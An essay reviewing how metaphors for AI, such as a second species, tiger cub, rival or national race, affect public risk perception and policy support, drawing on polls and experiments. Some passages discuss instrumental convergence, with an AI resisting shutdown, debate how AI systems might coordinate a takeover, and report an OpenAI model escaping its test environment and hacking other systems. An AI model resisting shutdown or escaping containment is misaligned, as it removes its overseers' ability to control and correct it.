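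In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence doesn't bring with it a drive to dominate. He defines intelligence as the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, whatever the goal is. Humans have both traits because both evolved in competition with other humans. Engineers can build intelligence without the drive to dominate, so Pinker thinks people who fear a takeover are projecting human ambition onto machines.

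The standard reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever a system's final goal is, some intermediate goals will help it, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't fear death or want power. The gorilla comparison fits this reply quite well, because most people who clear a forest want the land and have nothing against gorillas.

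Pinker's objection defeats the simplest version of the argument, that AI would seek power because clever animals do. It doesn't rule out that a system with other goals would seek power too. The remaining disagreement is over whether developers can build systems that pursue a goal within limits and let people switch them off. The species comparison is misleading if they can, but roughly right about the danger if they can't, even though AI systems are nothing like animals.

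AI experts disagree about whether advanced AI would have drives of its own. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on or study machine learning. It found that 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, while 37% thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own. Only 21% knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, so many of those who doubt that such drives would emerge may never have considered the standard argument for them.

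### How the choice of animal changes the policy

In a 2024 talk, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, suggested thinking of AI as "a new digital species". He told his audience not to take the phrase too literally, and predicted that people would come to see AI systems as companions. His comparison may lead people to imagine a partner, whereas Russell's gorilla comparison leads them to imagine being displaced.

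Most of the policies in this table are inferences from the image, because the people who use these images don't always propose one.

| Image | What it makes salient | Policy it suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla or orangutan, with people as the ape | A large gap in ability | Containment, or not building the system | People design AI and can test it |
| Tiger cub | Something harmless now and dangerous later | Careful rearing, or getting rid of it | Developers can change a model more deeply than an owner can change a tiger |
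| Domesticated animal | Owners choose which animals breed | Breeding standards and liability for owners | Hobbyists and criminals can modify published models |
| Digital companion | Help and company | Coexistence | The companion belongs to a company |
| Invasive animal | Spread that nobody can reverse | Exclusion and inspection before release | Most AI systems don't copy themselves |

The invasive animal is the only one of these images that doesn't depend on a claim about intelligence. Rabbits overran Australia by breeding quickly. They were easy to release but almost impossible to remove, and by 1938 the authorities were testing a disease to kill them. The image fits the publication of a model's parameters, which a company can't undo, and it suggests inspecting a model before release. It is less relevant to a powerful system that stays inside one company.

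Even comparing AI to the same animal doesn't settle which policy to support. Hinton told CBS News, in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, that people are like someone with a "really cute tiger cub", who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. In the same interview, he criticized companies for lobbying against regulation and said they should spend about a third of their computing power on safety research. In Shanghai, he said that a tiger's owner has two choices, to train it not to attack or eliminate it. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports that he told a festival in Tenerife in October 2026 that getting rid of the tiger wasn't an option, because AI offers too many benefits.

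Hinton now prefers to compare AI to a mother. A mother is far more capable than her baby, but the baby can control what she does by crying. She may wish she could sleep, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. Hinton hopes developers can give a superintelligent system a similar concern for people, one it wouldn't want to remove even if it could rewrite its own code.

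This reverses the tiger comparison by making people the infant instead of the owner, and the policy changes from keeping control to making sure that whoever has it is kind. It is also a weaker argument, because mothers show that a less capable being can influence a more capable one, but nobody knows how to train a maternal instinct into a machine. Hinton admitted in August 2025 that the technical details were unclear, according to zhangxinyue (2025) of the Chinese outlet TMTPost. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called his idea "the wrong way to frame it".

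Hinton has also called for a ban on superintelligence while arguing that more powerful AI is inevitable, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. Readers could not infer this combination of views from his comparisons of AI to a tiger cub or a mother.

Supporters of the second species argument have also drawn different policies from it. Russell wants to redesign AI so that it cares only about human objectives and remains uncertain about what they are. Campanella wants global governance with public and private participants. Altman concluded that humans should merge with machines, because then there would be only one team. None of these proposals is a pause in AI development. No known experiment has tested whether hearing the tiger cub comparison instead of the gorilla one changes which policy people prefer.

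### The 2024 polls of arguments for AI risk

The second species argument is one of the few comparisons in this debate that anyone has tested on the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls in which Grace and Young surveyed about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Grace calls the work "small and scrappy" and says it was not carefully checked for errors.

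Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Each then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten of the arguments were real, and the eleventh was a control. It was introduced like the others as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

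In the poll's main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. Among people who read a real argument, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from roughly 24%. If 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, chance would produce an imbalance at least that large about 7% of the time. The poll is therefore weak evidence that the arguments raised people's estimates, but good evidence that any increase was small.

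#### Where the species argument came

Grace divides the arguments into rough groups by how much they raised people's estimates. The top group had three arguments about familiar human processes getting out of hand: people given enormous power might create futures that others would hate, AI could speed up the invention of dangerous technologies, and events could move too fast for people to control. The species argument was in the next group, with two other arguments about dangerous new agents. The weakest arguments included one about how poorly developers understand AI systems, the music control and, in last place, an appeal to expert opinion.

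This order is much less certain than it looks, because 500 people were split among eleven arguments, so only about 45 read each one. In a typical group of that size, nine would have raised their estimate and seven lowered it. An argument could therefore have moved several places if two or three people had answered differently. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a study would need about 250 people per argument to reliably distinguish one that raises the estimates of 20% of readers from one that raises the estimates of 30%.

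The poll also tested an argument about "competent non-aligned agents", which describes much the same danger as the species argument but without the comparison to apes. The argument is that people will build AI systems that pursue their own goals, that those goals will conflict with human welfare, and that the systems will be capable enough to get their way. Both arguments fell in the same group, so there is no sign that the animal comparison made the danger more persuasive. But the texts also differed in other ways, and with 45 readers each, the poll could have missed a sizeable difference.

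#### Problems with the measures

The music control ranked third for being compelling but third from last at raising people's estimates of catastrophe. People may have meant only that AI probably will change music. If so, "compelling" doesn't measure whether an argument persuades anyone that AI is dangerous. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but lowered their estimate of catastrophe from 26% to zero.

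The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same number twice. Those who chose from buttons gave much lower estimates from the start, perhaps because the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. Either effect could easily be larger than 1.3 points.

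Anchoring may also explain why expert opinion did so badly. The text gave 5% as an example of an expert's estimate of the risk. Half the participants had started with estimates of 11% or higher, so for many of them the 5% figure was a reason to worry less.

#### What happened when people saw the objections

In some of the smaller rounds, 40 people saw counterarguments listed under the argument. Of these, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. An imbalance that large would occur by chance only about 1 time in 80. Grace and Young didn't randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, so something else about those rounds could have contributed. Still, the result suggests that brief counterarguments about elephants and former colonies could cancel the small effect of the species argument, and voters will hear such objections from its critics.

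The poll didn't ask about regulation, a pause or any other policy.

### Tests on experts and on a live audience

Field's survey also tested whether a short text could change experts' minds. The 111 participants rated nine statements about AI, read one of four passages and rated the statements again. The passages were an excerpt from Russell on why AI might not do what people intend, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *Wired* news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly, but no passage had a statistically significant effect.

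The survey could have detected only a very large change, because 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage. Field also didn't choose the passages to test animal comparisons. Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible, but that doesn't show it persuaded them.

Field describes two worldviews among the experts, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and one that treats it as an uncontrollable agent. He says that people with the second view see future AI as more like a species than a tool. But none of the nine statements in his survey mentioned a species, so the comparison is his interpretation of a group of related answers. Participants who wanted highly capable AI soon tended to agree that people can always turn off a misbehaving system (3.4 on a 5-point scale). Those who wanted it never to be built disagreed (1.8). The survey can't show whether belief in the off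 switch leads to preferences about the pace of AI development or the reverse.

People's views shifted more at a live event. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

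The change was largest among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

These results look stronger than those of the AI Impacts polls, but the study had no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and some may have felt expected to be more worried afterwards. The talk also presented a whole case rather than the species argument alone. The most useful difference may be that Soares answered the counterarguments. Poll participants read counterarguments without replies and became less worried, whereas the Harvard audience became more worried. An experimenter could test whether replies matter by adding one to each counterargument for a random half of the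 participants.

In an older online test, reading essays about AI risk had a similarly modest effect. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reports that readers' concern rose by an average of half a point on a 10-point scale.

### From fearing a creature to supporting a law

People seem to find AI more dangerous when it resembles a living being. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed. But only 31% agreed with banning such systems outright and 41% disagreed, while 66% wanted the government to regulate them immediately. In 2023, the AIMS survey found 69% support for a ban on sentient AI, so the result depends heavily on the question or the sample. An image that makes AI seem alive could increase fear without increasing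 support for the strictest policies.

Voters who expect a catastrophe don't always make it a political priority either. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

Some people support AI safety rules without fearing a catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems and a mandatory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If the same is true of the wider public, a comparison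 that changes only how likely people think a catastrophe is will do little to change support for those policies.

Engagious didn't test a species message, but it found that describing a real incident made the danger more believable. In the first round, participants heard that the heads of AI companies were worried, which convinced liberals more than conservatives. In the second, they heard how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment in July and hacked other systems, in an attack involving the company Hugging Face. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect", although it gives no figures and the script changed in other ways too. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They also began to offer their own comparisons, from *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*.

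## What happens when AI is described as a rival to humanity?

Some of the Engagious participants brought up *Terminator*, which is about a war between people and machines. Calling AI a rival to humanity suggests a milder conflict, in which humans and AI systems have opposed interests and one side gains what the other loses. The species comparison doesn't depend on such opposition. People usually respond to a rival by uniting against it, for example by passing laws that reserve certain jobs or decisions for humans.

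A rivalry description can change policy opinion in this way only if it makes AI feel more threatening and that feeling increases support for a law. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately, and much of the work on the first step is about robots.

### Two kinds of threat

Psychologists who study relations between human groups distinguish realistic threats, which endanger a group's jobs, safety, wealth or power, from symbolic threats, which endanger its identity or values.

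*Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?* applies this theory to medical AI. It measured realistic threat by asking people whether AI would take doctors' jobs, raise unemployment among health workers and make it harder for medical graduates to find work. Researchers had used similar questions to study attitudes to immigrants. It measured symbolic threat by asking whether AI would fail to recognize what was unique about a patient's condition.

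The two threats could lead people to want different laws. Someone who fears losing a job might accept compensation or retraining. Money wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that only a human being should sentence a defendant. Researchers can't tell these people apart if they ask only whether AI is "threatening".

A rival group can also bring people together. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) explains that people favour their own group even when a coin toss decides who belongs to it. But everyone belongs to several groups, from a family to a nation to humanity, and people treat outsiders better when they have a wider group in mind. Robots might make people think of humanity as a group because robots don't belong to it. The paper gives the example that Latinos and Asians may eat different foods, but they all eat, unlike robots.

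An older theory, realistic group conflict theory, predicts the opposite. If robots leave fewer jobs, workers will compete harder for them and resent immigrants more.

### Is fear of AI a prejudice?

Robin Hanson, who calls AI systems humanity's descendants, thinks people fear AI partly because they treat it as an enemy group. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, published in Quillette, he calls this "othering", which means marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion or domination because it seems dangerously different. People do this when they expect a conflict and think refusing to trade or negotiate with the other side will serve them better. Hanson thinks the last few centuries show that trade usually works better.

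Like Boudry and Friederich, Hanson expects companies and customers to favour well-behaved AI, since both usually suffer when something goes wrong. He says economists don't think kindness is the main reason people obey the law. People fear punishment and disapproval, and he expects similar incentives to restrain AI. Any coalition that felt strong enough could still try to seize everyone else's property by force. Working adults, for example, could kill all the retirees and take their savings. They are deterred partly by the risk that a first seizure could make it easier for others to do the same to them.

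Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, accepts that worrying about AI means fearing an uncontrolled "other", but he denies that this is always a vice. He argues that if Bob enjoys murder and you don't, you may reasonably try to keep Bob from gaining power, and that tolerance "has never been a blank check". He agrees that people have often mistaken harmless differences for dangerous ones. But he points out that the people most worried about AI, such as Yudkowsky, generally care about the welfare of any AI that can feel, and don't object to minds that run on silicon.

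Hanson's accusation therefore depends on his prediction that AI systems will be no more likely than future humans to kill people or overthrow governments. Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't argue for this prediction enough. An AI system could learn to do a human job without acquiring human values, and the law might stop protecting people once AI systems held most of the power. The second point is more damaging, because the incentives Hanson relies on work only on systems that a court or company can still punish or withdraw, and people are most afraid of systems that are too powerful for anyone to punish or withdraw.

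Hanson also argues that human values will change so much that distant generations may seem as strange to us as AI does. Carlsmith replies that anyone who expects this and cares about the future has a reason to want more influence over it. But he admits that controlling the values of later generations makes him uneasy, and that the same unease should apply to controlling the values of AI.

A reader commented below the essay that Carlsmith left out Hanson's point that AI systems need not form a single coalition. Clever people could defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't, because being clever doesn't give them common interests. An AI system planning a takeover would have to recruit others, and any of them might expose the plan. A system trained to catch deception would have no particular reason to protect another AI. A second reader objected that this assumes many of the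 systems are reliably on people's side. If they aren't, divided AI systems could be as bad for people as united ones, just as centuries of fighting among colonial powers rarely saved the people whose land they wanted.

There is some evidence that prejudice affects attitudes to AI. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* tested many predictors of how much people care about AI systems' interests. Substratism, a bias against minds because of what they are made of, was among the strongest, but realistic threat and identity threat were not. That fits Hanson's suspicion that some people recoil from the idea of a metal mind. But someone can be indifferent to a machine's welfare without being afraid of it, so the result doesn't show that prejudice causes fear of AI.

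### What "us against them" hides

Describing AI as a rival to humanity makes it easy to see that an AI system might pursue something people don't want and resist attempts to stop it. But it puts all humans on the same side, including the owner of a data centre and the workers its computers replace.

In his own essay, Hanson divides the world differently, into three groups: AI systems, the people who own them or the hardware, energy, land and other things they need, and everyone else. As AI becomes more valuable, he expects the first two groups to gain wealth relative to the third, which includes almost everyone alive today. If the change came suddenly, most people could lose their ability to earn a living. He proposes insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of these assets if AI took most jobs. He prefers this to a local tax on AI because the profits might be concentrated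 in a few places.

Someone who thinks of the problem as humans against machines may never consider these policies. Like talk of evolution, a phrase such as "AI took your job" leaves out the employer, who could be taxed or sued. People who reject the rivalry description can still want regulation. Hanson, for example, opposed a moratorium on AI research but was willing to extend liability law to cover harm to outsiders.

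Describing AI as a rival also implies that AI systems are all alike. A chess program, a companion chatbot and an agent that writes software have different abilities and owners, so a law that suits one may be useless for another.

AI systems may seem more dangerous simply because they appear to form a group. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* reports that people who read about social media where AI agents talk only to one another were more likely to see AI as an existential threat. The effect was larger among heavy users of AI. Such platforms may suggest that AI systems have their own society, but readers could also be reacting to the lack of human supervision.

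### Robots and prejudice between people

Jackson and colleagues ran six studies on whether robots make people less prejudiced towards one another. In most of them, the out-groups were immigrants and people of a different race, religion or sexual orientation. The researchers report 3,312 participants in total, though the samples below add up to 3,022.

| Study | People | What differed between groups | Main result |
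|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | Nothing (a survey) | People more anxious about robots were slightly less prejudiced (correlations of −0.16 to −0.25) |
| 2 | 323 | An article saying that robots were taking jobs, or one calling this largely a myth | People rejected 0.38 of four out-groups as neighbours, against 0.59 |
| 3 | 599 | Whether people also rated a humanoid robot | Ratings of out-groups were 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale |
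| 4 | 729 | Whether an imaginary community included robot workers | White workers' average bonus exceeded Black workers' by $1.29, against $4.67 |
| 5 | 583 | An essay about robot workers, or about anxiety or breakfast | People identified with one more human group, but prejudice didn't change |
| 6 | 607 | A text and picture about robots, or about people | Ratings of out-groups were 5.2 points higher |

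The fourth study is the most convincing. Participants acted as treasurer and handed out bonuses averaging about $100 to people whose photographs they saw. Adding robots to the community shrank the racial gap in bonuses, and it's hard to see how participants could have guessed this aim. The gap between White and Asian workers also narrowed, from $2.58 to $1.18, but this change could be due to chance.

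Some of the other results have simpler explanations. In the third study, people judged an immigrant and a robot as possible military commanders on the same scale. The immigrant may have scored higher only because the robot seemed so unsuitable. In the sixth, people reading the text about robots were asked to consider how they "might feel about other humans", which comes close to suggesting the answer. The second study had no neutral article. The researchers also excluded 75 people who failed questions about what they had read, which could have made the two groups less alike.

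Jackson and colleagues think robots reduce prejudice by making people identify with humanity as a whole. In the fifth study, people identified with more groups but did not become less prejudiced, which supports only half of this explanation. The researchers suspect that dragging groups into boxes distracted participants. They used a simpler measure in the sixth study, and robots increased both identification with humanity and acceptance of out-groups.

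None of the six studies tested whether a common rival would unite people behind an AI law or make an agreement with a foreign government easier to accept, as campaigners might hope. The out-groups included immigrants but no rival country, so we can't tell from the results whether fear of machines would weaken the wish to beat China.

### Studies in which robots made people less generous

Similar experiments have produced the opposite result. In *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*, Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025) gave 400 people news articles adapted from those Jackson and colleagues had used. Those who read the more threatening version were less willing to help members of an out-group, but just as willing to help their own group. In two other experiments, with 270 people each, a video or a writing task about threatening robots also reduced willingness to help. In another, with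 161 people, thinking about robot threats made participants less helpful when they had the chance to write encouraging letters to someone in need. The researchers attribute the effect to collective anxiety, a worry about what will happen to one's group.

Their largest study is weaker than its size suggests. It covers 27,901 people in 28 European countries and finds that people who felt more threatened by robots lived in countries with lower scores for charitable behaviour. But each country has only one score, so the study compares only 28 cases. Richer countries also scored much higher, although the researchers took national income into account.

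The difference between the two sets of experiments may come from what they measured. Jackson and colleagues asked mainly about attitudes, and the treasurers in their bonus game were spending an imaginary community's money. Helping someone usually takes time or effort. A person could feel closer to immigrants as fellow humans and still be reluctant to help them because they expected hard times.

The two teams also presented robots differently. Jackson and colleagues' clearest results came from studies that placed robots beside people as another kind of worker or candidate, while Xu and colleagues compared high and low levels of threat. When Jackson and colleagues used articles about job losses, two of their three results barely reached statistical significance and the third fell short, so the true effect of such articles on prejudice could be close to zero. An experimenter would have to give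 the same people both sets of questions and add a neutral article to find out.

Jackson and colleagues had also found a conflicting pattern. Across 37 countries, prejudice rose more where automation had spread fastest over the previous 42 years, and rising unemployment partly explained the link. They suggest that people unite against robots they see as a distinct group, such as humanoid factory workers, but compete with one another when automation looks like ordinary economic change, as with a self-checkout counter. Workers who don't know that a machine replaced them may blame immigrants instead. If so, describing AI as a rival could reduce prejudice by giving people a different target, but no one has tested this.

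AI that seems too human may not unite people, even if they see it as a distinct group. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes experiments in which AI with apparent emotional abilities led people to see other humans as less human. A highly intelligent program with no emotional skills did not have this effect. So AI may be more likely to remind people of what they have in common if it seems intelligent but unemotional, since a chatbot that seems to care about them may blur the boundary between humans and machines.

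#### A preference for hierarchy

Seeing robots as a threat can also make people want a more strictly ranked society. *Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy* reports three experiments with a total of 1,128 people. All of them were in China, according to Dolan's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (2026).

In the first experiment, 270 people read either that robots might replace human labour or that robots were a fad. Those who read about replacement felt less in control of their own lives, and people who felt less in control preferred stricter hierarchies. The second experiment tested whether feeling less in control caused this preference. After reading one of the articles, half of the 400 participants wrote about a time when they had been in control, and the rest wrote about an everyday routine. The article about replacement increased the preference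 for hierarchy only among those who wrote about a routine.

In the third experiment, 458 people watched robots either succeed or struggle at tasks such as opening doors, then read about a society whose laws either were or weren't ready for AI. Watching the robots succeed made people prefer hierarchy only if they had read about the unprepared society.

A politician who describes AI as an enemy out of control may therefore encourage people to want strong authority in general. Describing rules that would work might avoid this. Both are guesses, because the researchers measured preferences about social rank rather than about AI laws, and Yu warns that people in more egalitarian countries might react differently.

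### "We" and "I"

*First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception* (2025), a paper in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, links using "we" rather than "I" to seeing AI as a greater threat. Its proposed "scope-expansion" explanation is that "we" makes people think about a wider range of people or consequences.

The word "we" may simply direct people's attention to society, where they already expect more harm, rather than make them see AI as an enemy. Clearer Thinking found that people were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking about harm to society and conflict with AI separately. The pronoun study measured perceived threat, so it doesn't show whether the pronoun also changes support for a law.

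### From feeling threatened to supporting a law

People who see AI as dangerous are much more likely to want restrictions on it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the AIMS survey of 1,099 American adults from summer 2023. It measured perceived risk by averaging respondents' agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm them personally, people in the United States and future generations.

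They measured support for slowing AI with three statements about public campaigns and government regulation, one of them worded in opposition. They measured support for a ban by combining responses to three proposals, which would ban AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. Average support was 4.8 for slowing AI and 4.7 for a ban, where 4 is neutral.

The table shows how each attitude was related to policy support among people with similar other attitudes, demographics, politics and exposure to AI. A value of 0.49 means people one standard deviation higher in perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations higher in support.

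| Attitude | Slowing AI development | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

On the original scales, a person who scored 1.6 points higher on perceived risk would typically score about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI and almost one point higher on support for a ban. Adding perceived risk to the analysis raised the share of variation in support that the analysis explained from 28% to 46% for slowing AI and from 20% to 46% for a ban.

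These are correlations, and Bullock and colleagues say they could not test what causes what. People who already want a ban may be more willing to agree that AI is dangerous. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would strengthen the link with the ban questions in particular, since all three were worded in favour of a ban.

The risk questions don't measure rivalry either. Someone who worries that criminals will use AI would agree that it may harm future generations, even if they don't believe that AI has interests of its own. The extinction statement comes closest to the rivalry story, and it received the least agreement, with an average of 3.9.

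Even if perceived risk does cause support, and by as much as these figures suggest, a rivalry metaphor of average effect would raise support only slightly. If it raised perceived risk by 0.14 standard deviations, the average advantage Sopory and Dillard estimated for metaphors, support for slowing AI would rise by 0.14 × 0.49, or about 0.07 standard deviations. A policy that began with 60% support would end with about 63%. The same calculation for a ban also gives about 63%.

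A story about an unstoppable rival could raise fear while weakening trust in government, because Bullock and colleagues' measure of trust included whether people thought governments had the power to regulate AI. On the same assumption about cause, trust would have to fall about three times as much as fear rose to cancel the gain in support for slowing AI. A single sentence seems unlikely to do that, but the loss of trust could matter more in a long campaign that presented the rival as unbeatable.

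The closest evidence of a direct effect on policy views comes from Heinrich and Witko (2024), which Bullock and colleagues cite. Presenting AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology. Losing jobs to AI is a realistic threat, but companies replace workers for ordinary commercial reasons, so people could want regulation without seeing AI as a rival.

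No known experiment has tested whether describing AI as a rival changes support for an AI law by making people feel threatened. An experiment could compare "AI is competing with humanity for control" with a literal statement such as "AI systems may make decisions that people now make", and measure both threat and support for a specific policy. If both rose, threat might still not be why support changed. One way to check, based on the second hierarchy experiment, is to also give some randomly chosen participants a text that reduces the feeling of threat. If the rivalry sentence no longer affected support for the law among those people, threat would be the likely cause.

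## What does calling AI a race between nations show, and what does it hide?

Describing AI as a race between nations divides people by country, whereas describing it as a rival to humanity puts them all on the same side. In a race, the threat is a foreign government that builds powerful AI first, so slowing down looks like a way of losing. But people have used the race image to argue for opposite policies, both blocking sales of advanced chips to China and allowing them.

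### Who talks about a race, and what they want

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people at most intellectual work.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

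In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Some administration officials came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would dominate for good.

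Dario Amodei made a similar case in 2024, proposing that an "entente" of allied countries build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. He called for slower development two years later, while still leading Anthropic. Also in 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

The Trump administration kept the race language but used it mainly to justify lighter regulation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how Trump revoked Biden's safety reporting rules soon after taking office, then issued an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race" that called for fewer barriers to innovation. His adviser David Sacks said that winning means the world "runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, selling chips abroad is progress. The chipmaker Nvidia agrees and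 calls export controls misguided, while Anthropic has invoked the same rivalry to ask for tighter controls.

Officials were still calling AI a race in 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of military systems because "speed wins". In May, Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* called China an "all-purpose bogeyman" in arguments against slowing down. Trump cited the race in September when he rejected calls for a slowdown. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* says companies and security officials have also used the race to resist antitrust and privacy rules and to win state support for large AI projects.

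Some of these people profit from the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. This is a reason to check such claims, but it doesn't show that they are false. Transformer also has an interest, since its main funder supported two of the research groups that it credits with shaping Biden's policy.

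### The case for staying ahead

China and the United States compete over AI, and both governments expect it to matter in war. Drexel argues in *Promethean Rivalry* that the two countries ought to cooperate on matters such as autonomous weapons and human genetic engineering, but that China is unlikely to. If they are nearly equal and one won't cooperate, each has a reason to lower its standards to avoid falling behind. Drexel therefore wants the United States to gain decisive technical superiority and use it to shape the rules. He also thinks China's weak safety culture is probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk, so spreading American AI might prevent more harm than a limited safety agreement would.

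On this view, racing is itself a safety policy. Its weakness is that, to gain a decisive lead over a competitor that is trying equally hard, American companies might have to take the same safety shortcuts that Drexel fears both countries would take if they were nearly tied.

Defenders of the race also doubt that China would show restraint in return. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a commentator at the American Enterprise Institute who thinks a country that paused alone would give China "an enormous advantage". He cites Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

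The timing of the danger is also disputed. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 essay collection from Perry World House, considers whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the uncertain period before AGI arrives. If the uncertain period is worse, getting through it quickly could be safer than prolonging it.

### How the language can do harm

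*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. In a race, developers may skimp on safety and governments may come into conflict. Talk of a race can make both more likely by persuading people that they are already in one.

Political scientists call this a security dilemma: one country invests to protect itself, the other sees preparation for an attack and invests in turn, and both end up less safe. Arbel and Tokson think race language can start this cycle as well as describe it. An anecdote in Transformer fits their view. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the American plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it harder for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

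China may not be running the race that American officials describe. Its main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI. Its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. A serious national attempt to build AGI would probably require gathering the country's computing power into one project, and the government has not done this. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and a published plan would not reveal a secret military programme. The evidence counts against a state-led Chinese sprint to AGI, though companies may still be competing to build it.

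McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* argues that American coverage of the AI race revives old fears of Asia, partly by describing a clash of civilizations instead of a dispute between governments. One writer traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius, and an American general said in 2023 that his side had a moral compass because it was a "Judeo-Christian society". Negotiation would seem pointless if the two cultures were opposed by nature.

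McInerney also warns that suspicion of the Chinese state spreads to people of Chinese descent. Under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, 88% of the people charged had Chinese heritage. Anger at a rival country can also fall on people with no ties to it. In 1982, when many Americans blamed Japanese carmakers for layoffs, a Chrysler supervisor and his laid-off stepson killed Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman.

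McInerney chose articles for close reading and didn't count how often such language appears, so the examples show that it exists but don't show that it is typical. The espionage cases also had causes other than talk of AI. Someone can criticize the Chinese government's surveillance, as McInerney does, without treating Chinese people as a threat.

### A sprint, an arms race and a space race

Speakers often merge three images that have different implications.

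| | Sprint with a finish line | Arms race | Space race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | Reaching AGI first and keeping the advantage for good | Holding a lead until the rival catches up | Achieving something spectacular first |
| Stopping | Gives up the prize, perhaps forever | Leaves a country behind unless its rival stops too | Costs prestige but little security |
| Safety | Every test takes time that the runner can't spare | Each side's weapons endanger the other, so limits can help both | Accidents mainly hurt the country that takes the risk |

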